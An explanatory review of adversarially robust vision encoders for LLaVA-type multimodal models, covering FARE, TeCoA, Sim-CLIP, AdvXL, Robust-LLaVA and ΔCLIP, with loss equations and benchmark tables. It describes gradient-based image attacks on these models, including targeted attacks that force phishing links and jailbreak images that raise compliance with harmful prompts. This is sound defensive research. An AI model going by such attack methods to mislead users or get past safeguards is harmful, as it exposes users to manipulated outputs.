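# Robust-LLaVA: large-scale adversarially trained vision encoders for multimodal language models

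## Adversarial images and the fine-tuned CLIP encoders, 2022 to 2024

Robust-LLaVA is a version of LLaVA, an open multimodal model (a language model that also takes images as input), with a vision encoder that resists adversarial images. These are images altered, usually imperceptibly, to make a model give a wrong or attacker-chosen output. In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) replaced LLaVA's usual encoder with encoders that other researchers had already trained on adversarial images at web scale, then trained the rest of LLaVA on the new features. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers had mostly made LLaVA's existing encoder more robust without changing the rest of the model.

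### LLaVA and its frozen encoder

In LLaVA, a vision encoder turns the image into a grid of feature vectors. A small connecting layer converts these into the format of the language model's word embeddings, the vectors it uses to represent words. The language model, Vicuna, then produces an answer from the converted vectors and the user's text. The vision encoder comes from CLIP, a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, that OpenAI trained on 400 million image-text pairs to give an image and its matching caption similar vectors.

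In the original design, from *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), the connecting layer is a single matrix $W$. If the encoder outputs $Z_v$ for an image, the language model receives $H_v = W Z_v$. Training had two stages. Stage 1 trained only $W$, on 595,000 images with captions, and kept the encoder and the language model frozen. Stage 2 trained $W$ and the language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers about images, with the encoder still frozen.

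The robustness papers mostly test LLaVA-1.5, an improved version of LLaVA, with a 7-billion-parameter language model. Liu, Li and colleagues described it in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). They replaced the matrix with a two-layer network, raised the image resolution to 336 by 336 pixels, and used 558,000 training samples in stage 1 and 665,000 in stage 2. Stage 1 took about 6 hours and stage 2 about 20 hours on eight A100 GPUs.

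The encoder stays fixed during training, so the connecting layer and the language model are trained on one particular set of features. If a new encoder produces different vectors for the same picture, they receive input they were not trained on. Every defence in this section has to deal with this mismatch.

### Attacks through the image

LLaVA learns by minimising the loss

$$L(x, p, y) = -\sum_{t} \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, p),$$

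where $x$ is the image, $p$ the text prompt and $y$ the correct answer, one token (word or word fragment) at a time. Each step from the pixels to this number is differentiable. During training, developers compute how the loss changes with each weight and adjust the weights. An attacker who has the weights can hold them fixed, follow the same gradients back through the language model, the connecting layer and the encoder, and adjust the pixels instead. This is a white-box attack, meaning one with access to the model's weights and gradients; a black-box attack does without them. Text is harder to attack this way because tokens are discrete, while pixel values can move in very small steps.

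The perturbation budget, ε, limits how much an attacker may change each colour value of a pixel. These values range from 0 to 255, so a budget of 4/255 lets the attacker change a value of 120 to anything from 116 to 124. The attacker may use the full budget at every pixel at once. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, describe changes at 2/255 as completely imperceptible and say that a user paying close attention could notice them at 4/255.

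Attackers can use the budget for different ends. In an untargeted attack they only want the answer to be wrong, so they look for the change δ that makes the correct answer least likely. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, write this as

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta, p, y).$$

In a targeted attack, the attacker picks an exact output, such as a link to a phishing site, and alters an image to minimise the model's loss on that string. The victim is an honest user who finds the image on the web and shows it to a model. A jailbreak attack pairs an altered image with a harmful request and optimises the image so that the model complies. The person making the request may well be the attacker, so the image need not look clean, and perturbation budgets are much larger.

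Adversarial images that Schlarmann and colleagues crafted against OpenFlamingo, a multimodal model, also worked against LLaVA, which has the same CLIP encoder but a different language model and connecting mechanism. They scored the captions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with human captions; higher is better and scores can exceed 100. On COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, LLaVA scored 25.5 on these images at 4/255, against 115.5 on clean ones. *Trustworthy Foundation Models via Integrating Context* (Mao and Yang, 2023) had already called CLIP "a single point of failure" for models of this type. The transfer result supports that description, and it made repairing the CLIP encoder look like the natural place to start.

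### Adversarial training

The standard defence is adversarial training: train the model on adversarial images made against it as it learns. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, framed it as a problem with two nested parts,

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big( \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x'), y) \Big).$$

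The inner maximisation finds the worst permitted version $x'$ of each image for the current weights θ. The outer minimisation then updates the weights to reduce the loss on that version. For continuously differentiable functions, Danskin's theorem guarantees that the gradient at the worst-case image gives a descent direction for the outer problem.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD repeats the step

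$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x_t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big).$$

Each step of PGD moves every pixel value a distance α in the direction that raises the loss, and then Π moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. APGD is a variant that adjusts the step size automatically. The papers here train with PGD, usually for ten steps, and test with APGD, usually for a hundred.

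Ten steps of PGD add ten forward and backward passes through the network to each update, which is a strong reason to fine-tune CLIP briefly rather than retrain it from scratch. Adversarially trained models also generally do worse on unaltered images, and the fine-tuned encoders differ mainly in how they try to limit this drop in performance.

### Three losses for a robust CLIP

Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, began with CLIP as a classifier. CLIP can sort images into classes it never trained on. Each class gets a prompt such as "A photo of a dog", and the chosen class is the one whose text vector has the highest cosine similarity (the smallest angle) to the image's vector. Ordinary adversarial training on class labels damages this ability. *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a survey of the field, attributes the damage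 to a broken match between image and text vectors. Mao and colleagues designed their method to protect that match.

The method, text-guided contrastive adversarial training or TeCoA, keeps the text vectors in the loss. For an adversarial image $z$ of class $y$, with image encoder φ, text encoder ψ and class prompts $t_1, \dots, t_K$,

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} = -\log \frac{\exp\big(\cos(\phi(z), \psi(t_y))\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp\big(\cos(\phi(z), \psi(t_k))\big)}.$$

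Minimising this loss moves the adversarial image's vector towards the text vector of the correct class and away from those of the wrong classes. Mao and colleagues reported an average robustness gain of over 31 points across ImageNet, the standard labelled image collection, and 15 datasets not used in training.

The original TeCoA training used a mild attack, with two PGD steps at a budget of 1/255. It ran for ten epochs (passes through the data) on a smaller CLIP model than LLaVA's. Schlarmann and colleagues retrained TeCoA with ten PGD steps and two epochs, using the same amount of compute. This raised clean ImageNet accuracy from 54.6% to 70.3%, and accuracy under attack at 1/255 from 35.8% to 53.2%. Later papers, including *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), adopted the revised settings. The TeCoA-4 encoder that Schlarmann and colleagues trained at 4/255, on the CLIP model that LLaVA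 uses, is therefore a stronger version of the original method and a fair comparison for the encoder they proposed.

Schlarmann and colleagues saw two problems with using TeCoA inside a multimodal model. First, TeCoA trains only against the names of ImageNet's classes, so nothing in the loss protects the features of things outside that list. Second, its loss uses cosine similarity, which ignores the length of a vector. Fine-tuning can therefore stretch or shrink the features without penalty, but LLaVA's connecting layer uses them without normalizing their length. They noted that retraining the connecting layer would fix the length problem, but they preferred a loss that avoided both problems and needed no retraining.

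Their method, FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), uses no labels and no text. It compares the new encoder φ with $\phi_0$, a frozen copy of the original one:

$$L_{\text{FARE}} = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\|\phi_0(x) - \phi(x+\delta)\big\|_2^2.$$

In words, PGD finds the altered image $x+\delta$ whose new vector lies furthest from the vector that original CLIP gives the clean image, and training then shrinks that distance. The clean image is itself one of the permitted choices (δ = 0), so a small loss also means that the new encoder agrees with the old one on clean images. Schlarmann and colleagues proved that this agreement carries over to classification. The change in cosine similarity between an image and any text is at most

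$$\frac{2\,\|\phi(x) - \phi_0(x)\|_2}{\max\big(\|\phi_0(x)\|_2,\ \|\phi(x)\|_2\big)}.$$

FARE's loss covers only the class token, the single vector that summarises the image, whereas LLaVA uses vectors for all parts of the image, taken from the second-last layer. This guarantee therefore doesn't cover LLaVA's inputs, and the evidence that FARE preserves what LLaVA needs is empirical. Schlarmann and colleagues found in early experiments that the class token was enough and that using all tokens required more computation without helping.

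They also measured each encoder's mean squared distance from original CLIP on 500 ImageNet images. On clean images, the distance was 292.7 for TeCoA-4 and 47.6 for FARE-4, the FARE encoder trained at 4/255. Under a 100-step APGD attack at 4/255, original CLIP's own vectors moved by 903.8, while the distance from original CLIP was 335.0 for TeCoA-4 and 81.9 for FARE-4. TeCoA-4 is therefore fairly stable under attack, but its features are far from those LLaVA expects. FARE is trained on ImageNet to minimize this same distance, so it was bound to do well. The measurements are more useful for explaining why FARE-4 fits into LLaVA than as evidence of its robustness.

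Hossain and Imteaj (2024), in *Sim-CLIP*, kept FARE's label-free recipe (ImageNet images, ten PGD steps, two epochs) and changed the loss. They pass the clean image and its altered copy through the same encoder, a "Siamese" arrangement with shared weights, to get vectors $R_c$ and $R_p$. With $S(a,b)$ for the negative cosine similarity of two vectors, the loss is

$$L_{\text{Sim-CLIP}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(S(R_p, \mathrm{stopgrad}(R_c)) + S(R_c, \mathrm{stopgrad}(R_p))\Big).$$

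The stop-gradient treats a vector as a constant during the update. One half of the loss moves the altered image's vector towards the clean image's vector, and the other half does the reverse. The stop-gradient is meant to prevent collapse, in which the encoder satisfies the loss by producing uninformative vectors. Earlier methods needed large batches or a second encoder to prevent this.

Hossain and Imteaj argue that squared distance works poorly in high-dimensional spaces, where all distances become nearly equal, and that angles capture meaning better. This seems to us a weak argument against FARE. For vectors of length one, squared distance equals two minus twice the cosine, so the two measures rank pairs identically and any crowding affects both. Sim-CLIP differs from FARE in two other ways. It ignores vector length, as TeCoA does, and its loss, as printed, contains no frozen copy of the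 original CLIP to serve as an anchor. Only the starting weights and the short, gentle training keep the encoder near the original.

### Results inside LLaVA

To test the encoders in LLaVA, Schlarmann and colleagues built a sequence of attacks, here called APGD-Ensemble, that later papers adopted. For each of 500 images, they ran 100 steps of APGD against each of the five human captions in turn, at reduced numerical precision to save time. They then dropped the images whose score had already collapsed and attacked the rest again at higher precision, starting from the most damaging alteration found so far. For question answering, they used the five most frequent human answers and added targeted attacks towards the words "Maybe" and "Word".

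Measured robustness depends heavily on the choice of attack. With FARE-4 in OpenFlamingo, the COCO score was 55.6 under an older single attack at 4/255 and 21.7 under the new sequence of attacks, which took a fraction of the computing time.

The table shows Schlarmann and colleagues' results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. COCO scores are CIDEr, and scores on VQAv2, a set of questions about images, are percentages. The mean also includes a second captioning set and a set of questions about text in images.

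| Encoder | COCO clean | COCO at 4/255 | VQAv2 clean | VQAv2 at 4/255 | Mean clean | Mean at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5 | 0.0 | 76.2 | 1.0 |
| TeCoA-2 | 98.4 | 30.3 | 66.9 | 21.8 | 61.6 | 19.0 |
| FARE-2 | 109.9 | 31.0 | 71.7 | 23.0 | 71.1 | 20.1 |
| TeCoA-4 | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2 | 31.7 | 55.2 | 24.0 |
| FARE-4 | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3 | 30.5 | 65.0 | 26.3 |

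TeCoA-2 and FARE-2 used a smaller training budget of 2/255. FARE's advantage over TeCoA is mostly in clean performance, where FARE-4 leads TeCoA-4 by 9.8 points on average. Under attack the lead is 2.3 points, and TeCoA-4 is slightly ahead on VQAv2. Even FARE-4 loses 60% of its COCO score at 4/255. On a test of whether the model reports objects that are not in the picture, FARE-4 scored 76.3 and TeCoA-4 scored 72.2, both well below the original CLIP's 84.5.

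Hossain and Imteaj compared the encoders in their own LLaVA tests. On COCO at 4/255, Sim-CLIP-4 scored highest at 90.3, compared with 83.5 for FARE-4 and 75.6 for TeCoA-4. But the same FARE-4 scored 40.9 in the table above. The original CLIP also scored higher in their test than in Schlarmann and colleagues' (13.5 against 3.1), which suggests that Hossain and Imteaj used a weaker attack. Their ranking might still hold, but their absolute scores cannot be compared with the earlier ones, and the 2025 experiments did not find a consistent lead for Sim-CLIP-4.

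The fine-tuned encoders did much better against targeted attacks. Schlarmann and colleagues used 10,000 steps of APGD to try to make LLaVA output each of six strings, with 25 images per string. At both 2/255 and 4/255, the attack always succeeded with the original CLIP encoder and never with TeCoA-4 or FARE-4. A fair test required a long run, because with only 500 steps at 2/255 the attack succeeded against undefended LLaVA just 59.3% of the time. An attack counted as a success only if the exact string appeared in the output, so a failed attack could still have produced a badly wrong caption.

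The jailbreak results were more mixed. Schlarmann and colleagues tested LLaVA with an existing white-box attack and 40 harmful prompts. With an unaltered image, LLaVA complied with 12 of the prompts using the original CLIP encoder and 13 using FARE-4. With an adversarial image, the counts rose to 24 and 15 at 16/255, and to 36 and 23 at 64/255. TeCoA-4 performed about as well as FARE-4. A robust encoder therefore removes much of the adversarial image's effect, but it does not stop LLaVA from complying with harmful prompts that succeed without an attack. They called this evaluation preliminary and warned that it might overestimate robustness.

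### The case for plug-in encoders, and the objection

A plug-in encoder is one that a developer can swap into a finished multimodal model without retraining the rest. FARE made this practical because its features stay close to those the connecting layer and the language model already use. Schlarmann and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning takes about 0.2% of the compute needed to train CLIP, and the resulting encoder can be reused in many models. They used the same FARE-4 encoder in OpenFlamingo, LLaVA-1.5-7B and the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA. In the 13-billion-parameter model, it scored 101.4 on clean COCO images, compared with 119.1 for the original CLIP. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) continues this approach, using the pre-trained model to limit how far the features drift.

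Schlarmann and colleagues also argued that retraining the multimodal model would be slow and expensive. This is hard to accept for LLaVA-1.5, whose full training takes about a day on one eight-GPU machine. The argument is stronger for models such as Qwen-VL, whose developers used 1.4 billion image-text pairs before instruction tuning.

Malik and colleagues objected in 2025 that the convenience sacrifices too much robustness. FARE does very little adversarial training, only two epochs on ImageNet, to avoid disturbing what CLIP has learned. Malik and colleagues added that fine-tuning degrades the features anyway, and that a language model cannot adapt to the degraded features without training on them. In their 2026 paper, they argued more strongly that closeness to CLIP "fundamentally limits achievable robustness".

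FARE's development gives this some support. In trials on a smaller CLIP, a learning rate ten times higher raised ImageNet accuracy at 4/255 from 14.8% to 20.2%, but lowered clean accuracy on other datasets from 48.6% to 44.4%. Schlarmann and colleagues chose the lower rate and acknowledged that this reduced robustness.

The TeCoA-4 results complicate this objection. TeCoA-4 has no closeness term, but it trained on the same images as FARE-4 for the same two epochs and is clearly more robust on ImageNet (44.3% against 33.3% at 4/255). Most of that advantage disappears inside a LLaVA that has not been retrained. Dropping the closeness term therefore seems to be of little use unless developers also retrain the connecting layer and the language model. If they do, they no longer need a lightly fine-tuned CLIP and can start from an encoder trained on far more adversarial images than two passes through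 ImageNet provide.

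## Web-scale adversarial training and the first Robust-LLaVA results, 2024 to February 2025

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), Wang, Li and colleagues introduced AdvXL, a method that extends adversarial training from about a million images to more than a billion. They used it to train two image classifiers, here called AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G. AdvXL-G has about a billion parameters, compared with about 200 million for the largest earlier adversarially trained ImageNet models. Both classifiers were already available to download when Malik and colleagues wanted an encoder with far more adversarial training than two passes through ImageNet.

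### How AdvXL made the training affordable

The compute needed for adversarial training depends on the number of images, the number of attack steps per image and the compute used in each pass through the network. A vision transformer, the type of network in CLIP and AdvXL, cuts an image into square patches, so small images take much less compute to process. With 14-pixel patches, a 224-pixel image has 256 patches and an 84-pixel image has 36.

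Wang and colleagues therefore split training into a long pretraining stage with small images and weak attacks, and a short fine-tuning stage with full-size images and stronger attacks. They tested each way of reducing compute on a small model trained on ImageNet, measuring accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. Shrinking the pretraining images from 224 to 112 pixels cut compute by three quarters and lowered this accuracy only from 54.5% to 52.5%. Randomly hiding three quarters of the patches saved as much compute but lowered accuracy to 46.5%. Using one attack step in pretraining instead of three halved the compute without reducing robustness. The fine-tuning stage was essential, since the model pretrained at 112 pixels reached only 39.3% without it.

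The other obstacle was labels. DataComp-1B, the web dataset that Wang and colleagues used, has about 1.3 billion images with captions but no class labels. They took a text encoder from CLIPA, a cheaper recipe for training CLIP-style models, and kept it frozen. For a batch of $n$ altered images with normalized vectors $u_i$, and captions with normalized vectors $v_i$, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j\cdot v_i/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_i\cdot v_j/\tau}}\right),$$

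where τ is a learned scaling factor. The loss is low when each caption picks out its own image from the batch and each image picks out its own caption. The attack alters the images to raise the loss, and training updates the image encoder to lower it. This resembles TeCoA, with captions in place of class names, so the training is not limited to the classes of ImageNet.

Both large models went through the same schedule:

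- 5.12 billion samples from DataComp-1B at 84 pixels, with two attack steps
- 38.4 million samples from ImageNet at 224 pixels, with three attack steps
- 6.4 million samples from ImageNet at 336 pixels, also with three steps

That is about four passes through DataComp-1B and 35 through ImageNet. FARE trained on about 2.6 million images over two epochs. The AdvXL encoders trained on roughly 2,000 times as many adversarial images, though most were small and the attacks on them were weaker. AdvXL-G took about 12 times the compute of the previous best robust model. Wang and colleagues estimate that using full-size images and strong attacks throughout would have taken about 20 times more compute.

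On ImageNet, AdvXL-G classified 83.9% of clean images correctly. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of white-box and black-box attacks, it scored 71.0% at 4/255, compared with 59.6% for the best earlier model. AdvXL-H had the same clean accuracy and scored 69.8% under attack. Both scores under attack are far above TeCoA-4's 44.3%, although TeCoA-4 is a CLIP encoder and was classifying through text prompts. AdvXL-G had not trained on attacks that limit the overall size of the change (its ℓ2 norm) instead of the largest change to any value, but it still scored 70.4% against them.

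It is hard to say how much of this comes from the data, because most of the scaling experiments changed the model, the dataset and the length of training together. In one comparison that did isolate the data, replacing ImageNet with a version about ten times larger raised a mid-sized model's accuracy under attack from 54.7% to 56.1%, with the same number of samples seen during training. Larger models also seem to need more data. Moving from that model to a ViT-H, the architecture of AdvXL-H, added only 0.2 points when training on ordinary ImageNet but 2.2 points when training on the larger version.

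Wang and colleagues released the weights of both models through their UCSC-VLAA lab's code repository, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024). Malik and colleagues did no adversarial training of their own for Robust-LLaVA. In their repository, they instruct users to download the AdvXL weights.

### The alignment test

A robust classifier may not be a good encoder for a language model, because its features only need to separate ImageNet's 1,000 classes, while LLaVA also has to describe scenes, read signs and answer questions about details. Training LLaVA with every candidate encoder would take a lot of compute, so Malik and colleagues first tested whether an encoder's features could be mapped onto CLIP's.

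They fitted a linear map $W$ from the robust encoder's vector $\phi_r(x)$ to the vector $\phi_c(x)$ that the original CLIP gives the same image. For a batch of $B$ images, the loss was

$$L_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\big\|\phi_c(x_i) - W\phi_r(x_i)\big\|_2^2.$$

This training changed only $W$ and ran for six epochs on a subset of ImageNet. The robust encoder could then work as a zero-shot classifier by comparing the mapped vector $W\phi_r(x)$ with CLIP's text vectors. Malik and colleagues attacked this classifier with ten steps of PGD at 1/255 to lower the similarity between each image and the text for its correct class.

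An encoder can do badly here in two ways. Its features may lack the information that CLIP's text vectors refer to, and then no linear map can recover it. Or the features may encode that information only weakly, so $W$ has to amplify it. This also amplifies any shift an attacker causes, since the mapped vector can move up to the norm of $W$ times as far as the original.

AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G scored between 40% and 85% under attack on six datasets, including ImageNet, pet breeds and human actions. A smaller transformer (ViT-B/16) and a ResNet-101, both adversarially trained on ImageNet alone, scored below 60% on all six. The AdvXL encoders also clearly outperformed the original CLIP, and in the appendix they beat two other robust models trained on ImageNet. Malik and colleagues chose them for LLaVA based on these results, without setting a minimum score.

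The test is a reasonable filter, but it doesn't show that scale was the cause, because the AdvXL encoders are larger, were trained on far more images, and had already learned to match images to captions. Malik and colleagues credited both the scale and the text encoder in 2025. Their 2026 paper, which repeats the test with a cosine loss and more encoders, puts more weight on the image-text training. The attack was also mild, at a quarter of the budget used in the main LLaVA results. The test uses one summary vector per image, whereas LLaVA receives a grid of vectors.

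### Building Robust-LLaVA

Malik and colleagues then trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with each AdvXL encoder, using LLaVA's two-stage recipe and settings. They call this "end-to-end" training, but the encoder stays frozen, and only the connecting layer and the language model are trained to use its features. Neither stage uses adversarial images, so any robustness has to come from the encoder.

The resulting models are Robust-LLaVA-H and Robust-LLaVA-G. Malik and colleagues compared them with LLaVA using the original CLIP encoder, and with LLaVA using FARE-4 or Sim-CLIP-4 as a plug-in encoder. They report that the AdvXL encoders were trained with a perturbation budget of 4/255, the same as FARE-4 and Sim-CLIP-4.

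Robust-LLaVA came out as a preprint in February 2025. The T2FM Workshop at ICCV 2025, a major computer vision conference, accepted it as an oral presentation, according to the list of accepted papers in the workshop's *Trust Before Use* (2025). The organisers scheduled the talk for 20 October 2025 in Honolulu and did not publish accepted papers in proceedings.

### Results under attack

The main test was APGD-Ensemble, the two-round sequence of attacks from Schlarmann and colleagues. It uses several reference answers, which matters because CIDEr compares a caption with all the human captions for an image. If an attack makes only one of them unlikely, the model may still produce a caption close to another.

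The table gives Malik and colleagues' scores at 4/255, with 500 images per dataset. COCO and Flickr30k are captioning sets scored with CIDEr. The others are question-answering sets scored by percentage accuracy. TextVQA's questions are about text in images, VizWiz's come from blind people asking about their own photographs, and OKVQA's require outside knowledge.

| Encoder or model | COCO | Flickr30k | TextVQA | VQAv2 | VizWiz | OKVQA |
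|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 3.57 | 1.52 | 0 | 0.52 | 0 | 0 |
| FARE-4 | 35.14 | 18.47 | 9.70 | 28.94 | 17.95 | 19.12 |
| Sim-CLIP-4 | 34.56 | 17.61 | 8.88 | 31.92 | 21.77 | 21.48 |
| Robust-LLaVA-H | 73.60 | 34.62 | 15.90 | 48.50 | 23.13 | 37.80 |
| Robust-LLaVA-G | 76.59 | 38.75 | 14.54 | 49.28 | 24.92 | 39.56 |

Under attack at a budget of 4/255, Robust-LLaVA-G keeps 69% of its clean COCO score, while FARE-4 keeps 30%. At 8/255, Robust-LLaVA-G's score falls to 47.12, still above FARE-4's at 4/255. The gain on VizWiz is much smaller, about three points over Sim-CLIP-4. With 500 questions, the standard error of an accuracy near 25% is about two points, so that lead could easily be chance. The leads on COCO, VQAv2 and OKVQA are far too large to be explained by chance.

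Malik and colleagues report average gains of 2× in captioning and 1.5× in question answering. The captioning figure comes from the first three columns, where Robust-LLaVA-G averages 43.29, FARE-4 21.10 and Sim-CLIP-4 20.35. Robust-LLaVA-G's average is 2.05 times that of FARE-4, the better of the two baselines. In the other three columns, Robust-LLaVA-G averages 37.92, which is 1.51 times Sim-CLIP-4's 25.06. FARE-4 averages 22.00 there, which would give a ratio of 1.72, so the paper's figure uses the stronger baseline.

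The "captioning" average oddly includes TextVQA, a question-answering dataset, and mixes CIDEr scores with percentages. Moving TextVQA to the question-answering group changes the ratios only slightly, to 2.15 for captioning and 1.53 for question answering.

The choice of attack matters more. The appendix also reports results for a single APGD attack with 100 steps at reduced numerical precision. On COCO at 4/255, switching from this attack to APGD-Ensemble lowered Sim-CLIP-4's score from 60.68 to 34.56, FARE-4's from 61.07 to 35.14, and Robust-LLaVA-G's from 93.21 to 76.59. On VQAv2, even the original CLIP appeared to withstand the single attack, scoring 34.80%, but it scored only 0.52% under the ensemble.

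Robust-LLaVA-G's COCO score was about 1.5 times FARE-4's under the single attack and 2.2 times under the stronger ensemble. This is encouraging, because a defence that only makes gradients harder to follow would probably lose some of its advantage under a stronger attack. The "2×" figure describes the advantage under one particular attack, and a still stronger attack could raise or lower it.

FARE-4's COCO score at 4/255 is lower here than the 40.9 Schlarmann and colleagues reported, while its clean score is higher, so it is safer to compare scores within one table.

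### The cost on ordinary images

The clean scores from the same experiment are less favourable to Robust-LLaVA.

| Encoder or model | COCO | Flickr30k | TextVQA | VQAv2 | VizWiz | OKVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 126.49 | 85.86 | 44.08 | 75.66 | 38.79 | 59.04 |
| FARE-4 | 117.26 | 68.14 | 33.40 | 66.56 | 42.65 | 54.24 |
| Sim-CLIP-4 | 106.80 | 64.45 | 24.86 | 65.08 | 42.49 | 53.04 |
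| Robust-LLaVA-H | 108.43 | 59.79 | 25.14 | 66.36 | 33.31 | 53.40 |
| Robust-LLaVA-G | 110.40 | 65.18 | 24.34 | 68.02 | 37.82 | 54.88 |

Malik and colleagues write that both Robust-LLaVA models maintain "comparable clean performance", and clarify elsewhere in the paper that they mean comparable to the best existing robust methods. This is a fair description of Robust-LLaVA-G compared with Sim-CLIP-4. Robust-LLaVA-G is slightly ahead on four of the six datasets, level on TextVQA and behind on VizWiz.

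Robust-LLaVA-G compares less favorably with FARE-4. The two are roughly level on VQAv2 and OKVQA, where Robust-LLaVA-G is ahead by 1.5 and 0.6 points. It is behind by 3.0 points on Flickr30k, 4.8 on VizWiz and 6.9 on COCO. On TextVQA it scores 24.34 against 33.40, more than a quarter lower, which is too large a gap to call "comparable". The VizWiz result is hard to interpret because both fine-tuned encoders score higher there than the original CLIP.

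Robust-LLaVA-G's clean performance is substantially lower than the original CLIP's on most tasks. Its score drops by 13% on COCO, 24% on Flickr30k, 10% on VQAv2 and 45% on TextVQA. These results do not support the claim in the paper's introduction that the model is robust "without compromising performance on vision-language tasks". The project page more accurately describes "reasonable clean performance".

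AdvXL's training images may contribute as much to the drop on TextVQA as adversarial training does. Most text in a photograph is unreadable at 84 pixels, and ImageNet labels rarely require a classifier to read. In an appendix experiment consistent with this explanation, Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA with a non-robust ViT-L encoder pretrained only on ImageNet and its larger version. The model scored 106.53 on clean COCO images, close to Robust-LLaVA-G, but only 11.18 on TextVQA.

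Whether the added robustness is worth the loss in clean performance depends on how often a model receives adversarial images. On COCO, Robust-LLaVA-G would have a higher average score than FARE-4 if more than about one image in seven were adversarial at 4/255. On TextVQA, more than about two in three would have to be. On VQAv2 and OKVQA, Robust-LLaVA-G scores at least as well as FARE-4 on clean images and far higher under attack. These averages count all errors equally, so they understate the value of robustness where an attacker can choose a damaging error.

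### What else differs between the systems

Robust-LLaVA-G and FARE-4 differ in much more than the method of adversarial training:

- FARE-4 and Sim-CLIP-4 use CLIP's encoder, with 304 million parameters. Malik and colleagues give 632 million for AdvXL-H and 1 billion for AdvXL-G. (Wang and colleagues list AdvXL-H at 304 million, which looks like a slip, since it is the size of the smaller ViT-L.)
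- The AdvXL encoders learned from DataComp-1B and ImageNet. FARE-4 and Sim-CLIP-4 began with what CLIP had learned from 400 million other image-text pairs.
- More than 99% of the images in AdvXL's training were 84 pixels wide, and only the last 6.4 million were at 336. LLaVA-1.5 was built around a CLIP encoder that takes 336-pixel images.
- The connecting layer and language model trained on AdvXL's features in Robust-LLaVA. With FARE-4 and Sim-CLIP-4, they had to work with features they had never trained on.

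The last difference weakens the paper's argument more than the others do. Malik and colleagues claim that large-scale adversarial training and retraining LLaVA both help, but their main comparison changes both at once, so it can't separate their effects. They released no LLaVA model retrained with FARE-4 or Sim-CLIP-4 alone as its vision encoder.

In an appendix run, LLaVA trained with the non-robust ViT-L as its encoder scored only 6.71 on COCO under a single APGD attack at 4/255. Retraining the rest of the model therefore did not make up for the encoder's lack of robustness.

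The other run used the ViT-B/16 that had done poorly in the alignment test. This encoder is less than a third the size of CLIP's, and its adversarial training used only ImageNet. Under the single attack at 4/255, it scored 53.46 on COCO, below FARE-4's 61.07, but its average over VQAv2, VizWiz and OKVQA was 32.66, close to FARE-4's 32.23 and Sim-CLIP-4's 32.94. On clean images it did much worse than FARE-4, averaging 45.53 on those three sets against 54.67 and scoring 77.31 on COCO against 117.94.

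A small robust encoder can thus match the plug-in encoders on attacked questions without any web-scale data, once LLaVA has trained on its features. Robust-LLaVA-G has better clean performance and is much more robust, averaging 41.32 on the same questions and scoring 93.21 on COCO. Either its larger encoder or its larger training set could explain the difference, and the 2025 experiments cannot separate the two effects. Malik and colleagues returned to the question in 2026 with an encoder the same size as CLIP's.

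## Matched comparisons and whole-model adversarial training, 2025 and 2026

*Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) combined web-scale adversarial training of the encoder with adversarial training of LLaVA itself. It came out in January 2025, a month before Robust-LLaVA. Wang and Xie had both worked on AdvXL. The paper's new encoder, ΔCLIP, is a CLIP model trained on adversarial images from the start, without the ImageNet classification stage used for AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G.

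### Double Visual Defense

ΔCLIP learned from DataComp-1B, with an equal mix of the original web captions and machine-written ones. As in AdvXL, Wang and colleagues kept the text encoder frozen and trained the image encoder to match adversarial images to their captions. They also added a caption-writing loss, which had improved both clean and robust performance in early trials. Training had three stages:

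- 5.12 billion samples at 112 pixels, with two attack steps at 4/255
- 512 million samples at 224 pixels, with three attack steps at 4/255
- 128 million samples at 336 pixels, with four attack steps at 8/255

The last stage used 20 times as many 336-pixel samples as AdvXL's last stage. The whole run took about a week on a pod of Google's TPU v4 chips.

ΔCLIP's zero-shot accuracy at 4/255 averages 54.6% over the 15 datasets that Wang and colleagues report, compared with 23.8% for FARE-4. The gap is largest on car models (88.0% against 12.7%). ΔCLIP does worse only on satellite images.

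Wang and colleagues then built two kinds of LLaVA around ΔCLIP. They trained ΔLLaVA in the usual way and Δ²LLaVA with adversarial instruction tuning. At each step of this tuning, an attack altered the image to make the model mispredict the answer, and they trained the model to give the correct answer anyway. They made one version with attacks at 4/255 and another at 8/255. The table gives their results under the attack sequence from Schlarmann and colleagues.

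| Model | COCO clean | COCO at 4/255 | COCO at 8/255 | VQAv2 clean | VQAv2 at 4/255 | VQAv2 at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with CLIP | 121.7 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 71.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| LLaVA with FARE-4 | 106.8 | 52.8 | 30.4 | 66.4 | 30.5 | 20.7 |
| ΔLLaVA | 120.1 | 100.1 | 76.4 | 74.8 | 59.6 | 41.1 |
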